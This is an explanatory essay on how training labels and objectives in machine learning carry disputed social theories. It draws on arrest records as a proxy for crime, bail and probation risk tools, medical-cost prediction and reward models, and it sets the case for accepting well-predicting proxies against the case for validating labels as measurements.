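# Disputed social theories inside AI objectives and training labels

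## How a label or an objective comes to contain a theory of society

Developers build a machine-learning system around a numerical target. A risk tool in a criminal court estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Hospital software estimates a patient's future medical bills, a video service ranks clips by the chance of a click, and companies tune chatbots towards the answers that paid raters picked. These targets stand in for what people care about, which is crime, illness, satisfaction and good answers. Each is a decent substitute only if some claim about society holds, for instance that police catch offenders equally often in every neighbourhood. Social scientists dispute many such claims, but developers still build them into working systems, usually without arguing for them, because they can't train a model without choosing a target.

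A *construct* is something people care about but cannot observe directly. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives the example of mathematical ability, which a teacher can assess only through something like an exam. *Operationalisation* is the step from a construct to a procedure that yields numbers. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that people use in place of a construct. In an example from *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), an employer might use past salary as a proxy for the quality of an employee, which would build existing pay gaps between men and women into the measure of quality.

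A *label*, or target variable, is the recorded value that a model learns to predict. COMPAS, for example, is a commercial risk assessment instrument (a tool that scores a person's chance of some future event) used in the American justice system. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that the COMPAS documentation defines its label, recidivism, as a new misdemeanour or felony arrest within two years. An *objective* is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to maximise, such as the number of clicks on a recommender's suggestions.

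A *reward model* is a separate model that scores a language model's outputs. Raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". A *specification* is a written statement of how a model should behave. It might include a rule that the model should admit uncertainty rather than guess.

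Some labels contain much more theory than others. Hardt and Recht describe tomorrow's closing value of a stock index as a fairly robust target for prediction. Loan default depends more on someone's decision about what counts as default. A Federal Reserve dataset they describe defines it partly by whether a payment on any one account is 90 days late. Crime is the most difficult of the three to label, because a court file can show that a person was arrested and convicted, but both outcomes depend on whom the police were watching.

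### Forty arrests and twenty

Let x stand for whatever a model has to go on about a person: age, past record, address. If one ignores false arrests, then

P(arrest | x) = P(offence | x) × P(arrest | offence, x)

In words, if the police arrest only people who have offended, the chance of an arrest for a person like this equals the chance that such a person offends times the chance that the police arrest them if they do. Police also arrest innocent people, which adds another unknown term and makes everything below harder. A judge wants to know the probability of an offence. The probability of an arrest given an offence, or detection for short, depends on policing. Arrest records contain only the product of the two.

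Suppose districts A and B have 1,000 residents each, and the police record 40 arrests in A and 20 in B. Here are two theories of why the counts differ.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrests on record | 40 | 20 |
| Theory one: people who offend | 100 | 100 |
| Theory one: share of them the police arrest | 40% | 20% |
| Theory two: people who offend | 100 | 50 |
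| Theory two: share of them the police arrest | 40% | 40% |

Both theories yield the same arrests, and so do many others. If 50 people offend in A and the police catch 80% of them, while 200 offend in B and the police catch 10%, the records again show 40 arrests in A and 20 in B, even though B has four times as many offenders.

A model trained on these records will put the risk at 4% in A and 2% in B, which is correct as a forecast of arrests. The problem arises when a judge reads it as a forecast of crime. Concluding that residents of A are twice as likely to offend requires assuming theory two, or at least equal detection in the two districts. Reading the 4% literally, as the probability of an offence, requires the much stronger assumption that the police catch everybody. Under theory one, residents of A and B are equally likely to offend, and the scores differ only because of where the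 police are.

More records won't show which theory is right. With 10,000 residents in each district, there would be 400 arrests in one and 200 in the other, and both theories would fit as well as before. Hardt and Recht write more generally that additional data cannot repair a poor target variable, and that a model with more data only gets better at capturing the flaw.

The same difficulty arises outside crime. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the same identity for any data in which each recorded case is real but some real cases go unrecorded. Medical records are like this, since many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the task of separating the two probabilities "ill-defined", because a missing record could equally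 mean that the person is unlikely to have the condition or that their condition is unlikely to be recorded. They warn that a model that assumes full detection explains such data perfectly but is still undesirable. Strong assumptions about the shape of the two probabilities only partly solve the problem. If both follow logistic curves (the S-shaped curves common in statistics), then according to *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) one can recover the two curves but can't tell which curve describes which probability.

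Knowledge from outside the records does help. Bekker and Davis's method assumes, roughly, that the answer is certain for some recognisable cases. For example, any web page with a "buy" button is commercial, so the share of such pages labelled "commercial" gives the labelling rate. For the two districts, one would have to identify a group of people in each who had definitely offended and count how many of them the police had arrested, but such groups are hard to find.

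### A claim, a definition and a judgement of value

Equal detection is an empirical claim, so whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. It enters the system together with two decisions that are easy to confuse with it.

Choosing a label involves deciding what the concept means. COMPAS counts any new misdemeanour or felony arrest. Someone who thinks courts should worry only about violence might accept every figure about detection and still reject the label, because they mean something else by "risk". Using the prediction involves a value judgement about what to do with it and who should bear the burden, such as how many people a court may jail needlessly to prevent one offence. Hardt and Recht describe such a choice in tools that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Many defendants miss hearings because they lack transport or childcare or cannot leave work,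 and a settlement in Harris County, Texas, deals with some of those causes. A county that predicts absences and jails people with high scores has taken a different view of who should bear the burden.

Jacobs and Wallach make a similar distinction, but with two categories instead of the three used here. They treat disputes about how to measure an agreed concept as disputes about the assumptions of measurement. They call disputes about what the concept is "debates about values", and want them held openly, outside the mathematics, where the people the system affects can take part. But meaning and value seem worth separating, because two people can agree on what reoffending is and still disagree about whether a 10% chance of it justifies a month in jail.

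A test can refute only the empirical claim. Theory one implies that a good survey of crime would find about as many offenders in B as in A, and theory two implies half as many. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) applies this reasoning to American data, using national surveys of drug use and of crime victims. It estimates a group's offences by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate. (In theory one, 40 divided by 0.4 and 20 divided by 0.2 both give 100.) Surveys rest on assumptions too, and this kind of test can mislead because people forget things and lie. But it can still contradict the theory, which can't be assumed true in advance, because *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that real arrest rates vary substantially by place and type of offence.

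A survey of crime cannot establish whether minor drug possession belongs under "risk to the public". Data can still show how much the scores would change if possession were removed from the definition, or how many more people a stricter threshold would send to jail. An opinion poll could even show what most citizens prefer, but not whether the majority's preference should decide the matter. Anyone testing whether detection is equal must first decide which offences count, because police solve some kinds of crime far more often than others.

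A reward model also combines an empirical claim, a definition and a value judgement. The empirical claim is that a rater's choice reveals what the rater values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reasons to treat this claim with care, since raters judge under instructions and time pressure, within a cultural context, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The definition is whatever the instructions mean by "better". The value judgement concerns whose choice prevails when raters disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the standard way of fitting a reward model can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's interests into one ranking. That rule can take effect without anyone voting for it or noticing it.

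### Why the choice is seldom debated

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a target developed inside a company. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media firm from June to November 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

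Staff had no agreed definition of a lead's quality. Some tied it to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining a good lead as one the dealer could finance. Because dealers approve different people, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. The team needed records of past approvals for this, but few dealers shared theirs, so it turned to credit scores. CarCorp had these for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped from one supplier to the next. The business analysts, drawing on market analysis and some word of mouth, said that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan, so the data scientists tried to sort people into those above 500 and those below. Their models were barely better than chance around the threshold. Free tax data did not help, and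 they decided against buying a commercial dataset that they could not try first. The project halted two months later.

Under matching, most people have some chance of reaching a dealer, but dealers get more of the customers they already favour, even where that preference reflects prejudice. Under the 500 rule, people below the line may never reach a dealer, while dealers may have to consider some borrowers they would once have passed over. Passi and Barocas do not think that either version is plainly preferable. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics, and they moved from one version to the other because of the data they had. Both versions also used the dealers' definition of quality, whereas a borrower might have defined a good match as one with a low interest rate.

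That is one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in others they observed there. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they improvised in much the same way. One set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart conditions hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Another wanted to measure the "work ethic" of first-year college students, and used the gap between the grades a student earned and the grades their test scores would suggest. That label contains the bold theory that the gap reflects effort, when a night job or a sick parent can also lower a student's grades. The data scientist had some evidence for the label, because students' work-ethic scores correlated with whether they stayed on and graduated. But jobs and sick parents also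 make people drop out, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores measure work ethic.

Practitioners do sometimes think about validity. One of the 15 dropped a project on coeliac disease after realising that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results to learn from. But Guerdan and colleagues found that practitioners compromise on validity more readily than on accuracy. One interviewee would not proceed with a model that scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of predictive performance. There is no comparable cut-off for validity, which takes several kinds of evidence and a good deal of argument to establish.

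Many teams also inherit their target along with a dataset. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how machine-learning researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020, and found that in most areas of research the majority of papers relied on datasets created for a different task. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Benchmarks test models and do not usually train them, so these figures are indirect evidence about training labels. But measurement is the whole job of people who build benchmarks, and people who merely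 need a label are probably no more careful.

Developers test a model by holding back part of the data and seeing how well the model predicts it, but the held-back labels come from the same process as the rest. Passi and Barocas note that if that process mislabels both parts in the same way, the developers cannot tell when the model is wrong. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) works through a stylised case with a simple model of reoffending and a more complex one that also uses the person's neighbourhood. The complex model predicts arrests better, because heavily policed areas produce more of them, but for some settings of the example it predicts actual offences worse. In those settings, a developer with only arrest records would pick the worse model because it scores better on the held-back data.

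Division of labour also makes it easy for a theory to go unexamined. At CarCorp, outside firms supplied the credit ranges, business analysts supplied the rule about 500 and data scientists fitted the models, so nobody was really responsible for the theory connecting a credit score to a "good lead". The people involved in a court's risk tool are even further apart, since the police make the records, a vendor trains the model and a judge who has met neither reads the score. Researchers' professional training matters too. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists mostly check predictions on new data, whereas quantitative social scientists learn to test whether a measure captures its construct. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes a related complaint from anthropology about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. She thinks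 alignment research rarely examines assumptions such as the idea that one can infer people's values from their behaviour at all.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some think a proxy is justified if it predicts well and improves decisions, whatever theory it contains. Others want developers to treat every label as a measurement and validate it before anyone relies on it. A more political view is that the public, or at least the people the system will affect, should choose the target. And many AI researchers would rather not write down a target at all, and instead have the system learn its objective from what people do, choose and say.

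## The case for accepting proxies that predict well

People who defend imperfect proxies start from the fact that a judge at a bail hearing has to predict what the defendant will do if released. If a court rejects a risk tool because arrest is a poor stand-in for crime, the judge still has to decide, using the same file of past arrests and his or her private theories of crime. Defenders mostly concede that the proxies are flawed, but they think the fair comparison is with what courts do now, and that a flawed proxy can do better.

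Their best-known evidence comes from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, obtained the records of 758,027 defendants who faced a bail decision after an arrest between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on part of these data, using age, current charge and criminal record but not race, and tested it on cases left out of training. The outcome they call "crime" is, in the New York data, failure to appear in court, because under state law judges were supposed to consider only flight risk.

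The judges' decisions did not match the model's risk rankings. The model gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear, yet judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court. To test whether judges were just tolerant of risk, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges, who hear similar cases more or less by chance. If strict judges ranked people as the model does, the extra defendants they jail would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and all of these extra people could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

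Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. The policy would cut failures to appear in court by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without increasing failures to appear. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, 58% of the reduction in failures to appear and 44% of the reduction in jailing would remain.

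These gains are hypothetical because the simulation also assumes that judges follow every recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

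In the bail study, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts, and it did better than the judges themselves. Other things the judges noticed in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner or clothes, seem to have misled them more than they helped.

Algorithms don't always predict much better than people, though. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes a study by Dressel and Farid in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. They never met the defendants, which may have spared them the distractions of a courtroom, but a court considering buying a tool should still test it against its own judges before assuming it predicts better.

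The New York result is less informative about disputed proxies than its fame suggests. Courts know who failed to turn up, so the headline figures need no theory about policing. Treating a missed hearing as flight does require a theory, since some people miss hearings because they couldn't get childcare. The same ranking would also reduce re-arrests by 11.1%, and a replication on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large counties, with failure to appear or re-arrest as the outcome, found an 18.8% reduction at the same release rate. Reading either of those figures as a reduction in crime again requires the assumption about detection. The researchers also chose bail because the law makes it depend on little besides a prediction. They say it would be foolish to conclude that one can improve sentencing merely by predicting reoffending, because sentences also serve other aims, such as retribution.

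Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that all prediction, whether by a model or a judge, assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrest will assign Black people more risk. She compares the algorithm to a precise mirror and the judge to a cloudy one, and argues that rejecting the algorithm leaves the inequality in place and makes it harder to see. She is also wary of adjusting a tool's scores to undo police bias, because nobody generally knows the true offending rates.

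### Wrong in level, right in order

A forecast of arrest usually understates the chance of an offence, but this matters less if a decision depends only on the order of the scores. A probation office that can closely supervise 100 people needs to know which 100 are the riskiest, but not exactly how risky they are.

Write p(x) for the chance that person x offends, and d for the chance that the police arrest an offender. If d is the same for everyone, and one again ignores false arrests, the chance of an arrest is d × p(x), and for any two people

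d × p(x) > d × p(y) exactly when p(x) > p(y)

If every offender is equally likely to be arrested, ranking people by their chance of arrest gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of offending. Take three people whose chances of offending are 30%, 20% and 10%. If the police catch 40% of offenders, the three people's chances of arrest are 12%, 8% and 4%, which are too low but in the right order. False arrests don't change the order either, provided that innocent people all run the same risk of arrest and offenders all run the same higher risk.

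The order can break when detection differs from person to person. In that case

x ranks above y by arrest exactly when p(x) / p(y) > d(y) / d(x)

Suppose the second person lives on a heavily patrolled street, where the police catch 70% of offenders. That person's chance of arrest rises to 14%, the highest of the three. The second person overtakes the first once detection on that street passes 60%, which is 1.5 times the rate for the first person, because the first person is 1.5 times as likely to offend. So detection doesn't have to be exactly equal for the ranking to be correct, and the larger the real difference between two people, the more unequal detection can be. If detection varies only between districts, the ranking within each district stays correct, but comparisons across districts can be wrong, and a court that serves a whole city makes those comparisons every day.

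Ranking people correctly also doesn't help a court that uses a fixed threshold. If the court detains anyone with more than a 15% chance of offending, it should detain two of the original three people, but using arrest scores of 12%, 8% and 4%, it would release all three.

A video platform could defend clicks in the same way, by arguing that they put videos in roughly the order that satisfaction would.

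### A target that other people can read

A judge's target is private, and even the judge may not know what it is. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) supports this with psychology research, including experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were around but persistently denied that the others had influenced them. A judge could be just as sincerely mistaken about why they released one defendant and jailed another.

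To train a model, somebody has to write down its target. A firm that wants a model to choose salespeople has to specify an outcome, such as revenue, and an outsider can then ask whether that choice was sensible. The outsider can also change one fact about an applicant and run the model again, which is impossible with a hiring manager. The target is also fairly easy to change. When the bail researchers retrained their model to predict re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery, the simulated reduction in those re-arrests rose from 13.3% to 57.3%, with the same number of people in jail. The new model still did better than the judges on missed hearings.

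For Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, this argument holds only if developers store the training data and the objective and make them available for examination. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Even a written target does little good if nobody questions it, as happened with the car-loan leads at CarCorp.

An example from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues shows a further limit. Suppose teachers write weaker letters of recommendation for Black applicants than those applicants deserve. A model that knows each applicant's race can learn that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for it. This works because the teachers' bias has not affected the grades. If the college's professors also graded Black students unfairly, the model would learn the professors' bias, and an outsider who read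 the objective, "predict college grades", would see nothing wrong with it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues recognise the general danger, and give past arrest records as an example of data that may carry discrimination forward.

### Testing a tool against arrests

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when someone begins supervision. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, social ties, drugs and alcohol, and attitudes. Officers use the score to decide who gets the most intensive supervision and services.

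Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested whether a PCRA score means the same thing for Black and white offenders. Their abstract gives a sample of 34,794 people, but the main analysis covers 33,074, after they matched each Black offender with a white offender of the same sex, age and type of offence. They checked arrest records for at least a year. Their main outcome was arrest for a violent crime. They call this "the most unbiased criterion available" because police have less discretion over arrests for robbery than for drug use, and because victims' accounts show much the same racial pattern as arrests.

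| PCRA risk class | Black offenders arrested for violence | White offenders arrested for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 16% | 14% |
| High | 23% | 19% |

If we compare a randomly chosen person who was later arrested for violence with one who was not, the first has the higher score 72% of the time when both are Black and 75% when both are white. The difference was not statistically significant by the study's strict standard. At the same score, white offenders were slightly less likely than Black offenders to be arrested for violence, so the tool modestly overestimates white offenders' risk. Black offenders scored higher on average, 7.4 against 6.2 on an 18-point scale, and criminal history accounted for two-thirds of that gap. Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that a gap in average scores does not make a test biased, though using the test may still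 have unfair consequences.

These tests all measure how accurately the scores predict arrest, which does not by itself show how accurately they predict offending. The scores of 4% and 2% for districts A and B would pass this kind of test perfectly even if equal numbers of people committed offences in each.

Skeem and Lowenkamp anticipate this objection, which they call "bias predicting bias", and reject it for three reasons. Criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well in both groups. The other parts of the PCRA, such as work and drug problems, improve the prediction. Similar instruments also predict offences that people say they committed, or that others report about them. The first two reasons are weak because the outcome is still arrest. Someone without a job may, for example, spend more of the day where the police can see them. The third is the right kind of evidence because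 it comes from outside police records, but it concerns instruments other than the PCRA.

Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician who has built risk tools for courts, would ask critics how large the bias is. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, accept that some officers unfairly target people in Black neighbourhoods, but leave open whether this happens often enough to shift arrest statistics significantly. They add that police often go where residents call them, and that biased data harm people only when they change what someone does. Arrests may even understate violence by Black offenders, because police tend to solve fewer violent crimes in poor neighbourhoods.

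Berk and Elzarka also use current practice as their baseline. They trained a model on records of 300,000 arraignments (first court appearances after arrest) in one large metropolitan area. Predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been wrong 43% of the time. When the model predicted no arrest, it was wrong 31% of the time for Black offenders and 32% for white offenders. It predicted a violent arrest for 12% of each group. They also point out that discounting violent re-arrests discounts the harm to victims, and that 92% of the 351 people killed in the city in 2018 were Black.

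They tested whether inflated police records were driving the forecasts. Using a version of the model trained only on white offenders, they reduced Black offenders' counts of serious prior arrests by taking square roots. The share of Black offenders whom the model expected to be arrested for violence rose from 16% to 21%. They suspect this happened because the model had been trained on untransformed counts, so the test is largely inconclusive. The test also left the outcome label, arrest, unchanged.

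Still, it is reasonable to ask for numbers, and the PCRA results indicate how large the error would have to be. People in the high class were about 1.4 times as likely to be arrested for violence as people in the moderate class. If the two classes offend equally often, police must be about 1.4 times as likely to arrest violent offenders in the high class, which is quite possible. To explain the gap between the high and low classes, police would have to be about ten times as likely to arrest those in the high class, which is hard to believe. The defence is therefore much stronger for decisions that treat the extremes differently than for decisions that depend on a few points near a cut-off.

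It is less clear that critics should have to do the measuring. They would need a survey or some other source outside the arrest records, while the agency that wants to use the tool usually has more money and better access to data. Mayson has doubts about going back to unaided judges, but she also calls arrest a poor proxy for crime and thinks it unacceptable for an agency to predict "any arrest" just because it is easier to measure. She argues that if no data fairly represent serious crime, there is no basis for predicting it, and the state should not use force against people because of a risk it cannot measure. That would rule out the judge's guess as well as the tool's score, and the case for imperfect proxies depends on comparing the two.

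## The case for treating labels as measurements that must be validated

A comparison between a risk tool and a judge is only as informative as the outcome used to score them, and Jacobs and Wallach want developers to examine that outcome before making the comparison. They regard a label as a measurement of a construct, so whoever chooses the label should state and test the assumptions that connect the two, as psychologists do with a new questionnaire.

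The approach goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. There is no true anxiety score to check an anxiety questionnaire against, so they proposed testing the questionnaire against a theory. If the theory is that anxious people sleep badly and that anxiety is different from shyness, then people's scores on the questionnaire should predict how they sleep and should not merely duplicate their scores on a shyness test. When such a prediction fails, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong, and the researcher has to work out which.

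Measuring even something as simple as monthly income requires assumptions. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month window, which began when the person applied. Human Rights Watch pointed out that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach note that the developers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and checking whether the calculated income changed. This would have tested *reliability*, which is whether a measure gives the same answer when the thing it measures has not changed. A reliable measure can still be wrong, since a court's arrest records give the same count every time someone checks them, but that count may not match the number of crimes committed.

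### From a concept to a score

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) breaks measurement into steps, adapting a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Its running example is measuring how much of a language model's output demeans social groups.

Developers start from the *background concept*, everything people might mean by demeaning text. They then narrow this to an explicit definition, the *systematised concept*. They choose which groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also choose observable signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and decide how to combine the signs, here by adding up how often each one appears. They build *instruments* only after that, such as guidelines for human annotators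 or a classifier that counts the signs automatically. Finally, they apply the instruments to a sample of outputs to get the scores.

Machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only in broad terms, so the paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

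Writing down the middle step also lets more people take part. Someone with a disability may have no opinion about a classifier's code but could well object that the list of signs leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) offers a template for the systematised concept and a worksheet for checking it.

### Testing the scores

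Developers have no answer key for demeaning text, so they have to gather several kinds of evidence that their scores capture it. *Content validity* is how well the definition and the instruments cover the whole concept and nothing else. Omitting "inspirational" weakens content validity, as does omitting common slurs from a list of signs.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same concept. The developers could compare their annotators' counts with those of a classifier that looks for the same signs. The comparison helps only if the other measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other tools that also use arrests as their label, and that this agreement would be falsely reassuring.

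Scores should also differ from measures of other concepts, a property called *discriminant validity*. Demeaning text is often hostile, so some correlation with hostility is expected. But if a furious complaint about a broken fridge scores as high as an insult to disabled people, the developers have probably measured hostility instead.

Scores have *predictive validity* if they predict something that is outside the concept's definition but should be related to the concept. Models often produce demeaning text when the user's request mentions one of the groups, so responses to such requests should tend to get high scores. Testing on held-out data does not replace this check.

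*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. A company that suppresses every high-scoring output might block disabled people from getting help writing about their own experiences. This type differs from the others because a harmful consequence can be a good reason to stop using even an accurate measure. The psychologist Samuel Messick, who proposed it in the 1980s, thought that consequences were fundamental to validity. It seems clearer to consider them as part of the value judgement about how to use a score, separate from the evidence about what the score measures.

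Raters' choices between chatbot answers are also measurements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same types of validity to language models that grade other models' work.

### Medical bills as a measure of illness

The best evidence for this approach comes from software that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme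 and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The software's scores predicted costs similarly for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who tested the software on billing data held out from training would have seen no sign of racial bias. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted costs.

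The researchers then compared the scores with illness, using the hospital's electronic records to count each patient's active chronic conditions and test results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

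This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less to treat than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured people still go without care when they lack transport, cannot leave work or do not trust doctors. The label relied on the false measurement assumption that equally ill people have equal medical bills.

Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a failure of predictive validity, since patients with equal scores were not equally healthy. They also see a failure of discriminant validity, because only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so the 18% figure looks too low only when compared with the data on illness.

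Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how much too low the share of Black patients was. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital shouldn't expect a new label to close this gap, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no software has data on in advance.

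To test other labels, the researchers trained three models of their own. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost label and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions label. Each model also predicted the other two models' outcomes reasonably well. The models differed most on cost, with the highest-risk group accounting for 16.5% of all spending under the cost label and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions label.

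Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling the same number of patients by their predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of them worked, the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with them on a label that combined cost with chronic conditions. "Bias" here means the extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients at the same score, according to the health-policy foundation NIHCM. It fell by 84% according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. PBS reports nearly 50,000 such conditions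 before the change, so roughly 8,000 would have remained.

That is a large improvement from changing only the label. But the new label consists partly of chronic conditions, which the researchers also used to measure the bias, so some of the fall came from that overlap. The blood tests would have been a more independent measure. A trial on past records also can't show whether anyone's health improved.

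### Asking patients about their knees

In the hospital case, the researchers replaced one administrative record with another. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) instead used patients' own reports of pain. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, and the grade can influence who gets surgery. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and a doctor might conclude that the extra pain comes from something other than the knee.

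A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades will also miss whatever the radiologists miss. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the gap in pain between Black and other patients, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the pain that the grades didn't explain therefore seems to have had visible signs in the knee that the standard grade leaves out.

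This label also depends on a theory that people with equally painful knees give similar answers. If one group describes the same pain in stronger terms, the model may learn that difference in description. Because the model saw only X-rays, it could learn this only indirectly, through any clues the images contain about who the patient is.

### What a better label leaves unsolved

A count of chronic conditions has a similar weakness, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, gives the example of skin cancer, which American doctors typically diagnose at a later stage in Black patients. Biopsies may be very accurate, but training data drawn from them will include too few early cancers in Black patients.

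Something like this may have happened at the hospital. Black patients there had more chronic conditions on average than white patients (1.9 versus 1.2) but made fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 versus 4.9). People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in health at a given score was even larger than Obermeyer and colleagues found. The case against the cost label still holds, but a model trained on diagnoses would also underestimate the needs of patients who see doctors least.

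In using the scores, the hospital also assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. An extra nurse may not help some very sick patients, while a phone call might keep a moderately ill one out of hospital. This assumption cannot be tested with bills or diagnoses, because it concerns the effect of the programme.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways a label can differ from what decision-makers want to know. Using cost as a proxy for illness is an example of *outcome measurement error*, where the proxy differs systematically from what it is meant to measure. The other four arise when past decisions affected the outcomes in the data. The care programme can illustrate them all.

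| Source of bias | How it could arise in the care programme |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Bills understate the illness of people who have trouble getting care |
| Intervention effects | Past patients who joined the programme got extra care, which changed both their health and their bills |
| Selective labels | The hospital never sees how an enrolled patient would have fared without the programme |
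| Selection bias | Doctors enrolled some kinds of patient more often, so the data on patients without extra care contain few of them |
| Confounding | A doctor enrolled someone who looked frail, and frailty also affects later health but is not in the records |

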